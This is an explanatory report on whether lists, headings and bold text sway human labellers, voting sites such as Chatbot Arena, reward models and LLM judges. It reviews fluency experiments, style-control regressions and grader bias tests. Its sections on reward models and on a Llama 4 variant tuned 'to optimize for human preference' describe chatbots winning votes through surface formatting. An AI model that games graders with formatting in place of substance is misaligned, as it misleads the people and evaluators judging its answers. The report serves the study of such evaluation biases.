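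A rough calculation shows how much an effect of a given size could matter. Suppose a labeller forms an impression of how true each answer is, the two impressions vary independently by the same amount, and ease raises one of them by d. If the labeller chooses the answer that seems truer, the probability of choosing the easier one is:

$$P(\text{easier answer chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

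Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With d = 0.13, the labeller would choose the easier answer about 54% of the time, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn a bonus of about 0.15. With d = 0.37, the effect of repetition, the figures would be 60% and about 0.42. To produce the bonus of 1.0 in the example about leaves, the labeller would have to choose the list 73% of the time, which requires a d of about 0.87, more than six times the effect in Reber and Schwarz's experiment.

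These figures could be too low for pairs of answers with the same content. The labeller's impressions of two such answers will tend to rise and fall together, so even a slight difference in how easy they are to read could decide the choice more often, especially if the labeller can't record a tie. In most real pairs, though, the answers differ in content, which gives the labeller better reasons for preferring one. The difference in ease is probably also smaller, since even a plain black-and-white paragraph is much easier to read than yellow print on a white screen.

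Developers would find it hard to solve the problem by selecting less susceptible labellers, because someone who seems immune in one test could well seem susceptible in the next. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, measured how strongly repetition affected each of 166 people and measured it again about a week later. The two scores were barely correlated, probably because the standard measures are too unreliable to assess individuals.

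The calculation also assumes that labellers choose the answer that seems truer, but developers usually ask them which answer is better. In Vogel and colleagues' first experiment, clear print raised ratings of truth by 0.10 points and ratings of beauty by 1.00. If an answer's appearance influences labellers' choices, a list could gain far more from being attractive than from being believed.

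## What lists and headings do for readers

Most fluency experiments vary print, sound or wording, but a smaller group varies layout. Researchers give some people a text with bullets or headings and others the same text in plain paragraphs. They may then measure a benefit, such as how much readers find, understand or remember, or an impression, such as how much readers like or believe the text. A benefit would justify some reward for lists under the usefulness standard, while a good impression might justify it only under the preference standard.

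### Remembering the list and forgetting the rest

In *How bulleted lists and enumerations in formatted paragraphs affect recall ...*, Frank Jansen (2014) reported five studies with health flyers, direct mail letters and recipes. Each text contained a series of items, which some people read as a bulleted list and others as part of a paragraph. In three of the studies, people who saw bullets remembered more of the items. In two, they remembered less of the text around the list.

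The loss suggests that bullets partly shift readers' attention rather than increase it. Suppose a chatbot gives a bulleted list of four painkillers that people can take with a certain medicine, and adds underneath that anyone with liver disease should ask a doctor first. The bullets may help readers remember the painkillers but make them more likely to forget the warning. Whether the list deserves a reward therefore depends on where the important information is, but a fixed bonus for lists is the same either way.

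Jansen also found that bullets helped less when the items were of different kinds. A chatbot's list may mix a definition, an example and a piece of advice, and these results give less reason to expect a benefit from such a list.

Lists may help partly because they make rereading easier. *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, by Seki, reports two experiments. In the first, people remembered a list better when each item had its own line than when the items ran together. The second followed individual readers on a computer and found that separate lines let them go back to particular points. If this is why lists help, someone who reads an answer only once will benefit less from the layout.

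Numbered lists don't seem to help readers much more than bulleted ones. *Numbered lists, bulleted lists or paragraphs* (Pospiech, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, describes an online experiment in which 123 people saw a poster that argued for an environmentally friendly behaviour in a numbered list, a bulleted list or a paragraph. People who saw either kind of list remembered the poster better than people who saw the paragraph. A second Radboud thesis, *The Role of Structural Signals in Environmental Advertisements*, reports the same result with the same three versions and number of people, and found no significant difference in recall between numbers and bullets. The two theses almost certainly describe one experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

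Numbering can help readers remember more than they would from a plain paragraph. *Persuasion by numbers* (Janssen and Jansen, 2018) describes a 1986 experiment in which Lorch and Chen announced how many items were coming and numbered each one. Readers remembered more items, and more often in the original order. Lorch and Chen attributed the improvement to the extra time people spent on the numbered passages.

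### Understanding and finding things

People can remember the items on a list without understanding them. *Consumer understanding of climate targets is low and hard to improve* (Battocletti, Desiato and colleagues, 2026) tested memory and understanding in 1,500 people in the United States. The researchers explained the difference between two kinds of company pledge. A net-zero target requires deep cuts in all greenhouse gases. A carbon neutral target can rely entirely on offsets, which are payments for reductions elsewhere, and usually covers only carbon dioxide.

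One group read a full definition of each target in prose, another read bullet points, a third saw a colour-coded "traffic lights" version, and a fourth got no explanation. Everyone then answered eight multiple-choice questions asking whether a feature belonged to one target, the other or neither. They also stated the two main differences in their own words, for one point each.

| Explanation | Multiple choice (out of 8) | Own words (out of 2) |
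|---|---|---|
| None | 3.02 | 0.07 |
| Full definition in prose | 3.73 | 0.24 |
| Bullet points | 4.78 | 0.23 |
| Traffic lights | 4.24 | 0.18 |

Someone who guessed on every multiple-choice question would average 2.67, so the group with no explanation knew very little. The bullet group scored about a point higher than the prose group. But when people had to explain the difference themselves, the two groups scored about the same, and most people in both scored zero.

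Even the extra point may not be due to layout, because the prose gave the full definition while the bullets gave a concise version. Length is again confounded with formatting, except that here the formatted text is shorter. Readers may have found it easier to pick out the right features from fewer words.

In a follow-up experiment, Battocletti and colleagues tracked the eyes of 500 people as they compared three fictional smartwatches. When bullets explained the carbon neutral claim on one watch, people spent about 12% of their viewing time on that area, compared with 5% when the page only made the claim. Nobody could name both features of a carbon neutral target afterwards. The experiment shows that people can look at bullets for longer without learning what they say, but it had no prose version, so it can't show that bullets attract more attention than sentences.

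The evidence that headings help understanding is stronger. *Caption it! The impact of headings on learning from texts* (Prinz-Weiß and König, 2023) tested 51 university students on five science texts of about 500 words each. Half the students read the texts with a question in bold as a heading above every paragraph, and the rest read them without headings. Each text came with three questions about details and three that required an inference. On the inference questions, students with headings averaged 1.54 correct out of 3, against 0.82 for the others. This is a large effect (d = 1.00), though with so few students the true value could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.6. The difference on the detail questions was smaller (1.82 against 1.50) and not quite statistically significant.

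The large effect may depend on the kind of heading. Prinz-Weiß and König wrote headings that pointed to relations and processes in the text, which the inference questions also tested. They suggest the headings directed students to this material. A typical chatbot heading, such as "Overview" or "Key points", would give readers much less direction.

The students also predicted how many questions they would get right. Without headings, they overestimated their inference scores by 0.42 points on average, but with headings their predictions were close to accurate. The easy texts in Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler's experiment, by contrast, made students trust their own judgement more. Headings closed the gap mostly because the scores rose. The predictions hardly differed (1.44 with headings and 1.24 without), so there is little sign that the students became more cautious.

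Headings also help memory, at least for how a text is organized. In *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies*, college students read a text on 12 topics. Some had learned to build a mental outline as they read. Students who had this training, saw headings, or both remembered the topics and their order better than students who had neither. Headings may therefore provide some of the outline that a trained reader would build anyway.

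More headings aren't always better. Effortmark's *Good headings help, bad headings hurt* describes an experiment by Bartell, Schultz and Spyridakis in which engineering students read about arthritis, either on paper or online. The texts had no headings, or one about every 300, 200 or 100 words. On paper, the number of headings made little difference to comprehension. Online, one heading every 200 words worked best, and one every 100 words worked about as badly as none. A 250-word chatbot answer with three headings may therefore have more than is useful, but a grader that adds points for each heading would still reward the third.

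Layout should matter most to people looking for something specific. Prinz-Weiß and König cite eye-tracking research by Cauchard and colleagues in which headings helped readers search a text. They also cite work by Hyönä and Lorch in which headings reduced the need to look back at sentences that introduced a topic. This supports Lambert's point that people can use a structured answer more easily. But labellers comparing two answers aren't searching for anything, so they may give lists and headings too little credit for this benefit.

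### How a list loses its "because"

The list about leaves lost the "so" that connected two of its steps, and a loss like that can change what a reader goes on to do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a loaf of bread came out dense, and gets this answer:

> The loaf is dense because the dough hadn't made enough gas when it went into the oven. It made little gas because the yeast was working slowly, and the yeast was slow because the kitchen was cold.

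A typical bulleted version would be:

> - The kitchen was cold.
> - The yeast was working slowly.
> - The dough hadn't made enough gas when it went into the oven.

All three statements in the list are true and also appear in the paragraph. But the paragraph describes one problem and its consequences, while the list looks like three separate problems. A reader of the paragraph will put the next dough somewhere warm or give it more time, whereas a reader of the list may conclude that the yeast was bad and buy more, which won't help if the kitchen is still cold.

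Janssen and Jansen's account of how readers process a series explains why this happens. They distinguish the relation between the items, which is additive (this, and also this), from the relation between the whole series and the claim it supports. A list clearly signals the additive relation, which suits independent reasons. But here each item causes the next, so the layout suggests the wrong relation.

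To detect the damage, researchers would have to ask a question such as "Would fresh yeast have helped?" Someone who got that wrong could still recall all three bullets and get full marks on a memory test. Jansen, Seki and Pospiech all measured recall, so their results could overstate how useful lists are for explanations. Battocletti and colleagues came closer to a suitable test by asking people to state the differences in their own words, and bullets had no advantage on that question.

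Evers-Vermeul's experiment with schoolchildren showed that connecting words can improve comprehension, but results for adults are mixed. *Beyond Readability* rewrote two clinical documents to make the connections explicit. Readers understood a doctor's visit notes better in the new version, even though it had grown from 326 words to 1,219. For a description of a clinical trial, the median number of points recalled rose from 9.0 to 10.5, but readers made as many errors as before. The nearly fourfold increase in the length of the visit notes must have come from much more than added connecting words, so that result is only loose support for keeping such words.

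A list can keep the connections between ideas. For example, "The yeast was working slowly because of the cold" would fit in a bullet.

### Liking

People generally like lists. In 1992 the Dutch language magazine Onze Taal reported a test in which people chose the most attractive layout for a series of items in a textbook, a leaflet and an advertisement. The items varied in length and complexity. Large majorities chose the version with a dash before each item in all three genres, although the researchers had expected the genre to matter.

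Majorities like these could in principle explain a substantial bonus for lists, but people were choosing the most attractive layout of the same words, not the better answer.

Jansen's studies are less one-sided, as bullets improved readers' evaluation of the text in two of the five. Some readers may also like lists because they need the help lists give. In *Modifications to consent documentation with adults with communication disorders following brain injury*, a small interview study, participants commonly said that bullets made lists of side effects or study tasks more "straightforward". One said that a form in list format "makes more sense".

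The students in Prinz-Weiß and König's experiment liked their headings too. On average, they rated their agreement that the headings gave them a better overview at 4.08 out of 5, and their agreement that the headings disrupted their reading at 1.56. Their inference scores suggest that the headings did help them. But readers' impressions of a layout don't always match its benefit, as happened with Evers-Vermeul's schoolchildren. A preference for a layout is therefore some evidence that it helps, but not enough to establish it.

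### The number of points as a cue

Labellers may also judge how thorough an answer is by counting its points, which a list makes easy. Persuasion researchers have studied a similar shortcut since the 1980s, mostly by varying the number of arguments rather than their layout.

The best-known evidence comes from Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiments. As Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe them in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, people who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong messages they encounter tend to be longer and more detailed.

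An earlier experiment, reported in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), found nearly the opposite. People read a message with either two or six arguments, from someone likeable or unlikeable. Among those who expected to discuss the topic later, and so had a reason to think about it, six arguments changed opinions more than two did. The other readers responded to how likeable the communicator was, but not to the number of arguments. So the number of points doesn't reliably persuade people who aren't paying attention. It may persuade them only when they notice the number, and a numbered list would help them notice.

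Janssen and Jansen asked 265 Dutch adults to imagine that an insurer had refused to pay for their stolen laptop. The refusal letter gave four reasons, either strong or weak. Different versions announced "four reasons", introduced each one with "The first reason is" and so on, did both, or did neither. Every version was in running prose, so the experiment shows what numbering does without list formatting.

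Janssen and Jansen found no evidence that readers used the number of reasons in a letter as a shortcut. If readers had done so, numbering the reasons should have made them more aware of how many there were, and this awareness alone should have made the letter more persuasive. Full numbering made readers slightly more aware (p = 0.07, short of significance). Greater awareness went with more persuasion only when readers also remembered the reasons themselves, and that path added about a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale. In an earlier experiment, they found that a second reason made a letter more persuasive but a third did not, which also counts against a simple rule that more is better.

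Numbering may even have made readers more discerning. In fully numbered letters, readers rated the writer's likeability 4.8 on average when the reasons were strong and 3.8 when they were weak. In the other letters, the average was 3.9 either way. If numbered lists had the same effect on labellers, they would help good answers but not bad ones. However, this pattern appeared only for likeability, not for persuasiveness.

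Fully numbered letters scored 0.34 points higher on persuasiveness after Janssen and Jansen accounted for recall and readers' opinions of the text and writer. They suggest that readers appreciate the help, or take numbering as a sign that the writer has thought things through. The second explanation resembles the idea that labellers treat a list as a sign of effort. However, the persuasiveness scale included the statement "The writer formulates the rejection in an orderly fashion", so numbering could raise the score without making readers find the refusal more convincing.

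### Whether lists make text more believable

There is almost no direct evidence that lists make a text more credible. Pospiech's experiment comes closest, because it compared real lists with a paragraph in an advertisement. The lists improved recall, but the experiment found no difference between the versions in people's attitude to the advertisement, their attitude to the behaviour it recommended, or their intention to follow the advice.

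This result rules out a large effect but not a small one. If the 123 people were split evenly across the conditions, about 82 saw a list and 41 saw the paragraph. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.54, but only about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.13, the effect of print colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment. The measures are also only indirect measures of credibility, since someone can believe every claim on a poster and still not intend to do what it recommends.

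Lists could be less persuasive than paragraphs because bullets usually leave more blank space. In seven studies, Kwan, Dai and Wyer, in *Contextual Influences on Message Persuasion*, found that people are less persuaded by a short message when there is a lot of empty space around it. Readers seem to infer that the writer holds the opinion less strongly. The effect disappeared when people learned that a computer had set the amount of space at random, which suggests that they had been treating it as the writer's choice. But the studies varied the distance between the text and a surrounding border and kept the message's format the same. Readers may see space between bullets as good organisation rather than a lack of things to say.

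A recent experiment shows that presentation can make false information seem more credible, but it did not test lists. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts. Two were true and two were false, including one that promoted urine therapy. Depending on their group, people saw the texts as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

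| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format did not significantly change ratings of the true texts, but it raised ratings of the false ones by about 0.4 points in the chatbot conversation and 0.7 in the forum. People still rated the false texts below the middle of the scale on average, so they were less sceptical but not convinced. Even so, the gain is a concern because it narrowed the gap in ratings between true and false texts.

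Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero varied the conversational frame and kept the length and structure of the texts as similar as they could, so their results don't show whether a list inside a chatbot's answer is more believable than a paragraph. The formats also differed in other details, since the article had a photograph and the forum post had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise. The study covered only four topics, so the size of the effect could also depend on the particular claims.

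Research on headings has mostly measured outcomes other than credibility. Bartell, Schultz and Spyridakis tested comprehension. *The effect of heading frequency on comprehension of online information* (Schultz and Spyridakis, 2002) describes an earlier project, with data collection still under way, that covered comprehension, patients' anxiety and how easy a medical website seemed to use. Perceived ease is the first step in the fluency explanation, but it isn't the same as credibility.

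There is also little research on presentation more broadly. Karreman and Loorbach (2007), in *Paragraphs or Lists*, remarked that "surprisingly little research" had gone into guidelines for structuring text on websites. Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues (2022), in *Plain language summaries*, reviewed 90 articles on summaries of research for the general public. Guidelines for these summaries often recommend a clear structure or headings. Only eight of the studies compared different ways of writing a summary, and the reviewers found no empirical support for most of the guidelines' recommendations.

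Researchers could easily test this by taking Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's design and presenting every text as a chatbot's answer, half as lists and half as paragraphs with the same words. If lists raised the ratings of false answers more than those of true ones, they would make readers worse judges of the truth. If lists raised both equally, or neither, a labeller who preferred the list would probably be responding to something other than belief.

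## What votes on chatbot answers show about people's taste for formatting

Most experiments on layout measure how people respond to a single text, but a labeller chooses between two answers. Public comparison sites have collected hundreds of thousands of such choices from people who typed their own questions and voted for one of two answers from unnamed chatbots. The answers differ in content as well as layout, so researchers have to estimate how much the layout contributed to each win.

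### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry formula, but it gives a strength β to each chatbot instead of a score to each answer. In August 2024, LMSYS added terms for style to the formula, a method it calls style control:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here z_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, which can be length, list items, headings or bold text, and the coefficient γ_f is its weight. The regression estimates the chatbots' strengths and the coefficients together. If long answers win more often than expected from the chatbots' strengths, the coefficient for length goes up, and the estimated strengths of chatbots that write long answers go down.

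The coefficients are hard to interpret without their units. LMSYS first calculates the proportional difference between two answers, (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are their counts of a feature such as list items. Six list items against two gives 0.5, as does 60 against 20, and any list against no list gives 1. LMSYS then normalises these values. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and describes this step as standardising the differences over all the votes. One unit is therefore one standard deviation, or roughly a typical difference between two answers.

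The table shows the 2024 coefficients. The number in brackets is the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit ahead on that feature and the two answers are otherwise equal.

| Feature | Formatting only | Formatting and length |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.111 (52.8%) | 0.031 (50.8%) |
| Headings | 0.044 (51.1%) | 0.024 (50.6%) |
| Bold text | 0.056 (51.4%) | 0.019 (50.5%) |
| Length | not included | 0.249 (56.2%) |

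The coefficient for lists falls by 72% when the regression includes length, while the coefficient for length falls only from 0.267 to 0.249 when the regression includes formatting. So most of the apparent taste for lists could be a taste for the longer answers that contain them.

The difference between a list and a plain paragraph is probably more than one unit. The proportional difference lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation can't be more than 1, and the difference between a list and no list is at least one unit. If the standard deviation were 0.5, that difference would be two units, and the list would win 55.5% of the time by the first estimate and 51.5% by the second. These correspond to bonuses of about 0.22 and 0.06, much smaller than the 1.0 in the example about leaves.

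Lists, headings and bold text also tend to appear together. The regression that ignores length estimates that an answer one unit ahead on all three would win 55.3% of the time. Including length lowers the estimate to 51.8%. Such small advantages can still change a ranking, because many chatbots are close in strength and one that formats heavily benefits across many votes. When LMSYS adjusted for length and the three formatting features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

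### Figures from 2025 and 2026

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reported new coefficients for Chatbot Arena: 0.2381 for length, 0.0290 for headings, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold. One more unit of list use now meant a 50.5% chance of winning. The paper also added emoji and tone to the regression, so some of the effect earlier attributed to formatting may have been due to tone. Voters seemed to care about tone, since answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

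Votes in French show a similar pattern for lists. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 chatbots from the French government's comparison site. They estimated how each kind of formatting related to winning, first alone, then adjusting for the other kinds, and finally adjusting for length and several measures of wording. The table gives the chance of winning when an answer has one more unit of each kind of formatting.

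| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and wording too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 55.9% | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| Headings | 55.0% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Lists | 53.9% | 51.6% | 50.4% |

The last figure for lists is too close to 50% to show any effect. Bold text kept much more of its effect, and it raised the chance of winning more than length did in the same regression, where one more unit of length gave a 52.0% chance. These figures aren't directly comparable with Chatbot Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference in counts. Their method treats 22 list items against 12 as the same difference as 12 against 2, while LMSYS's method treats the second as much larger.

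Huang and colleagues found a much stronger taste for lists. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people voted on the chatbots online and at a conference on language models. The agents then trained their chatbots further, and people voted again. The coefficient for lists was 0.294 in the first round and 0.222 in the second, which correspond to a 57% and a 56% chance of winning. Both coefficients are at least seven times Chatbot Arena's 0.031, even though this regression also controlled for length.

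Part of the gap may be due to chance, since the two estimates used only 795 and 1,096 votes. The coefficient for bold fell from 0.223 to −0.007 between rounds, which shows how unstable such estimates can be. But the 95% intervals for lists start at 0.118 and 0.065, both above Chatbot Arena's figure.

Another possibility is that lists matter more when the chatbots are weak. In the French votes, a one-unit increase in list use raised the odds of winning by 13.8% between low-rated chatbots but lowered them by 5.4% between top-rated ones. Several of the chatbots in Huang and colleagues' first round often gave very short answers, so a list may have been a sign of a proper answer. The French comparison is only suggestive, because the ratings used to group the chatbots come from the same votes.

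### A preference for waiting

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) uses votes that people cast during ordinary conversations. The company's chat app occasionally shows users two answers, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another, without labeling them. The regression includes the differences between the two answers in length, number of Markdown elements and loading time.

Users preferred richer formatting and longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use Markdown and tended to rank lower. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. It also raised o4-mini's score, but not enough to move it from twelfth. This is consistent with users liking formatting, although two models from one company could have ranked low for other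 reasons.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking more deeply.

If that is right, it supports the idea that people also take a list as a sign of effort. A delay can't help someone understand an answer, as a list might. Nor does a delay make the answer feel easier to take in, so processing fluency is unlikely to explain its effect.

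However, slower answers may really be better, since a model may take longer when it reasons more. Scale AI acknowledges that its regression could omit a factor like this. Researchers could test the effort explanation by adding random delays to identical answers.

Votes on Chatbot Arena seem to show the opposite. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that among models with the same benchmark scores, voters preferred other models to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Caoui attributes this to reasoning models being slow, but the data don't include waiting times.

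Another possible reason for Caoui's result is that reasoning raises benchmark scores more than it improves answers to everyday questions. A reasoning model would then tend to give worse everyday answers than an ordinary model with the same scores. Scale AI's votes fit this explanation, since versions of Claude with extended reasoning beat the ordinary versions on difficult questions but had little advantage on the easier ones that most users asked. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict, and neither shows directly how people react to a delay.

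### Why votes can't isolate the effect of layout

All these estimates are observational, so some of the apparent effect of lists may come from other things that tend to accompany them, including stronger chatbots. In the French data, a chatbot's average use of lists, headings and bold correlated with its rating at 0.60. The regression accounts for part of this by including a separate strength term for each chatbot. One additional unit of bold was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning without those terms and 11.0% higher odds with them.

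The strengths can't account for differences among a single chatbot's answers, though. Suppose a chatbot answers most questions with a list but refuses some in one plain sentence. Voters reject the refusals because they wanted an answer. The chatbot therefore wins more often when it uses lists, and the regression may attribute those wins to the lists.

Developers also tune chatbots to please voters, which can lead the same chatbot to combine formatting with other traits voters like. Willison (2025) quotes Chatbot Arena's operators describing an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This version dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone. If a chatbot like this uses both lists and an enthusiastic tone, a regression that leaves out tone may overestimate the effect of lists on votes.

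Including length in the regression can create the opposite error. A chatbot writing a list may add points that it would have left out of a paragraph. If voters like the extra points, the list format has won votes by making the answer longer, but the regression attributes those votes to length. Excluding that benefit makes sense when measuring formatting bias, since comparing two answers with the same content would exclude it too. But lists may also be most useful in long answers, where it is harder to find anything, and a regression with only separate terms for lists and length can't detect this.

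Neither 0.111 nor 0.031 is therefore a reliable estimate of the effect of formatting when two answers have the same content. The true effect could lie outside that range, because both figures could be too high or both too low.

If formatting misled voters about which chatbots were most capable, adjusting a ranking for formatting should make it agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven benchmarks and found that this adjustment slightly reduced agreement with all seven. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 when they adjusted for formatting, and to 0.635 when they also adjusted for length and wording.

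Adjusting for formatting produced no statistically clear changes. This doesn't support the idea that formatting mainly hides differences in ability, but it also doesn't show that formatted answers deserved their votes, because a chatbot can be good at mathematics and still use more lists than its readers need.

### Differences between users

A small average effect can hide strong tastes that pull in opposite directions. Caoui used about 85,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how much tastes vary from one user to another, on the assumption that they follow a normal distribution. The average coefficient for bulleted lists was 0.031, and the standard deviation across users was 0.297. (The average matches LMSYS's figure for lists only by coincidence, because one unit here is about 22 bullet points.)

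On these figures, about 54% of users like extra bullets and 46% dislike them. If two answers were otherwise equal, a user whose taste for bullets was one standard deviation above the average would choose the answer with 22 more bullets 58% of the time, compared with 43% for a user one standard deviation below. Tastes for bold text varied even more across users, with a standard deviation of 0.68, but the standard deviation across questions within a topic was less than 0.1.

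The exact percentages depend heavily on Caoui's assumptions. Most users cast only a few votes, and the 2025 data identify them only within a single session, so there is little direct evidence on any one person. But if the broad pattern is right, no fixed bonus for lists can suit everyone, because some users would want a larger bonus than the average and others would want a penalty.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked at whole chatbots instead of formatting. They ranked the chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. These personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 under the Elo system, which updates ratings after every vote, but only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

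Gârbacea and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people's preferences differ, but a lot of the difference could be noise. The users asked an average of only 59 different questions each, and the rankings covered up to 20 chatbots. Even if everyone had the same tastes, personal rankings based on so few votes would differ widely. The result also depends heavily on the method, since both 0.43 and 0.04 come from the same votes.

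### Differences between questions

People's taste for formatting also depends on what they ask. Caoui found that formatting helped most when users wanted information or practical guidance. Tables were especially useful for those requests, but did little for writing tasks and sometimes made an answer less attractive.

Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the French questions by type of task. For requests for an explanation, each additional unit of list use raised the odds of winning by 14.4%. This was the only type with a clear effect. The estimates were 3.8% for writing tasks and −1.6% for advice. The advice estimate seems to conflict with Caoui's finding about practical guidance, but it comes from only 2,618 votes. The sorting was also rough, because it relied on keywords that nobody had validated for these data and left about a third of the questions in an "other" category. These estimates don't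 adjust for length either.

Bold text helped an answer more when people voted after a single question than after two or more. One more unit of bold raised the odds of winning by 30.1% in the first case and 7.4% in the second. For lists, the figures were 9.0% and 7.8%, too close to show a real difference.

If people use formatting as a shortcut when they have little else to go on, its effect should shrink as they see more of each chatbot. The results for bold fit that prediction, but those for lists don't. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or tastes.

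French voters favoured lists most clearly in explanations, where a list is most likely to drop connecting words such as "because", as in the example about the dense loaf of bread. This casts some doubt on the view that lists win votes because they help readers. The chatbots may have kept the connecting words inside their list items, or voters may not have noticed that they were missing. To find out, researchers would have to read the winning answers and test what people understood from them.

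## Whether automated judges favour lists more than people do

Votes on real answers can't isolate the effect of layout, so researchers have also asked both automated graders and people to compare answers with the same content but different layouts. If training adds to a preference that graders learn from people, graders should favour the formatted answer more than people do. Two tests compared graders with people, and their results seem to conflict. An earlier test covered only graders and found that they differ widely.

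### How much graders differ

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven small open chatbots to questions from Chatbot Arena. They removed the list formatting from answers that contained a list, which produced 200 pairs that should differ only in the list. They did the same for bold text, emojis and three other features, and gave the pairs to seven graders. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, with a tie counting as half a win.

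| Grader | Lists | Bold text | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model (trained to compare two answers) | 93.5% | 97.0% | 70.5% |
| Skywork-Critic (language model trained to judge) | 88.8% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 84.0% | 77.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 75.8% | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 68.5% | 95.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 50.5% | 98.0% | 55.0% |
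| Zephyr (chatbot used as a reward model) | 50.0% | 37.5% | 26.5% |

Two of the figures for lists are doubtful. In a more detailed breakdown, Zhang and colleagues give Zephyr 82% instead of 50%, and their counts for GPT-4 Turbo work out at 71%. But ArmoRM has 50.5% in both places, so the range still runs from about 50% to 94%. With 200 pairs, chance could move a rate near 50% by about 7 points either way, far too little to explain that range.

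A single cause that affected every grader equally would not produce this spread. A human taste for lists could still contribute to all the results, since no grader clearly preferred the plain version. But ArmoRM has almost no preference for lists, while another grader nearly always picks them. Human taste could explain that difference only if the graders learned it to very different degrees, which would depend on how developers train them.

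The other features also suggest that graders don't reward whatever makes text easy to take in. ArmoRM chose bold text 98% of the time but doesn't favour lists, which it probably would if it rewarded ease of reading. Graders also differ in whether they favour or penalise emojis.

The clearest evidence that training affects how much a model favours lists comes from two related models. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data designed to remove several other biases. This training lowered the model's preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%, and no change in readers' tastes explains the rise.

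These percentages show how consistently a grader prefers lists, not how large a bonus it gives them, since even a tiny bonus decides every otherwise equal pair. GPT-4 Turbo was allowed to declare a tie, and did so in 53% of the list pairs. In the rest, it chose the list 89 times and the plain version 5 times.

Zhang and colleagues report no human verdicts on these pairs, so their test shows that many graders prefer lists when the content is the same, but not that graders prefer them more than people do.

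### Reward models that match people's taste for structure

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4o answer them, and used the double rewriting method to make a structured and a plain version of each answer. Four reward models, three LLM judges, and people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, then compared the versions.

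Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and that people's majority verdicts favoured structure equally often. The reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 13% to 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature in the study, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness.

The participants preferred the longer version of an answer in only 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%, while the reward models chose these versions 60.1% and 47.5% of the time. So the participants were not simply choosing whichever answer looked more impressive. The result for length also makes it unlikely that they chose structured answers just because they were longer.

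However, the low disagreement on structure is only weak evidence that the reward models judge it as people do. If the majority preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, a grader that always chose structure would disagree with them on only 10.5%, slightly less than the reward models did. The reward models got the overall rate right, but there is little sign that they could recognise the pairs in which people preferred plain text. The test included only about ten such pairs, too few to measure this ability reliably.

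A reward model could therefore pass Bharadwaj and colleagues' test on structure and still push a chatbot to use lists for the minority of questions where people don't want them.

### LLM judges that choose Markdown more often than two readers

Soumik tested five LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs of answers, each pair giving the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs, which covered ten questions on each of five topics. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first answer would not be mistaken for a preference for Markdown.

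Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. A score of +0.76 without ties means the judge chose Markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%. With ties, the same score could come from 80% for Markdown, 4% for prose and 16% ties. The table gives the scores overall and by topic.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
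| All | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
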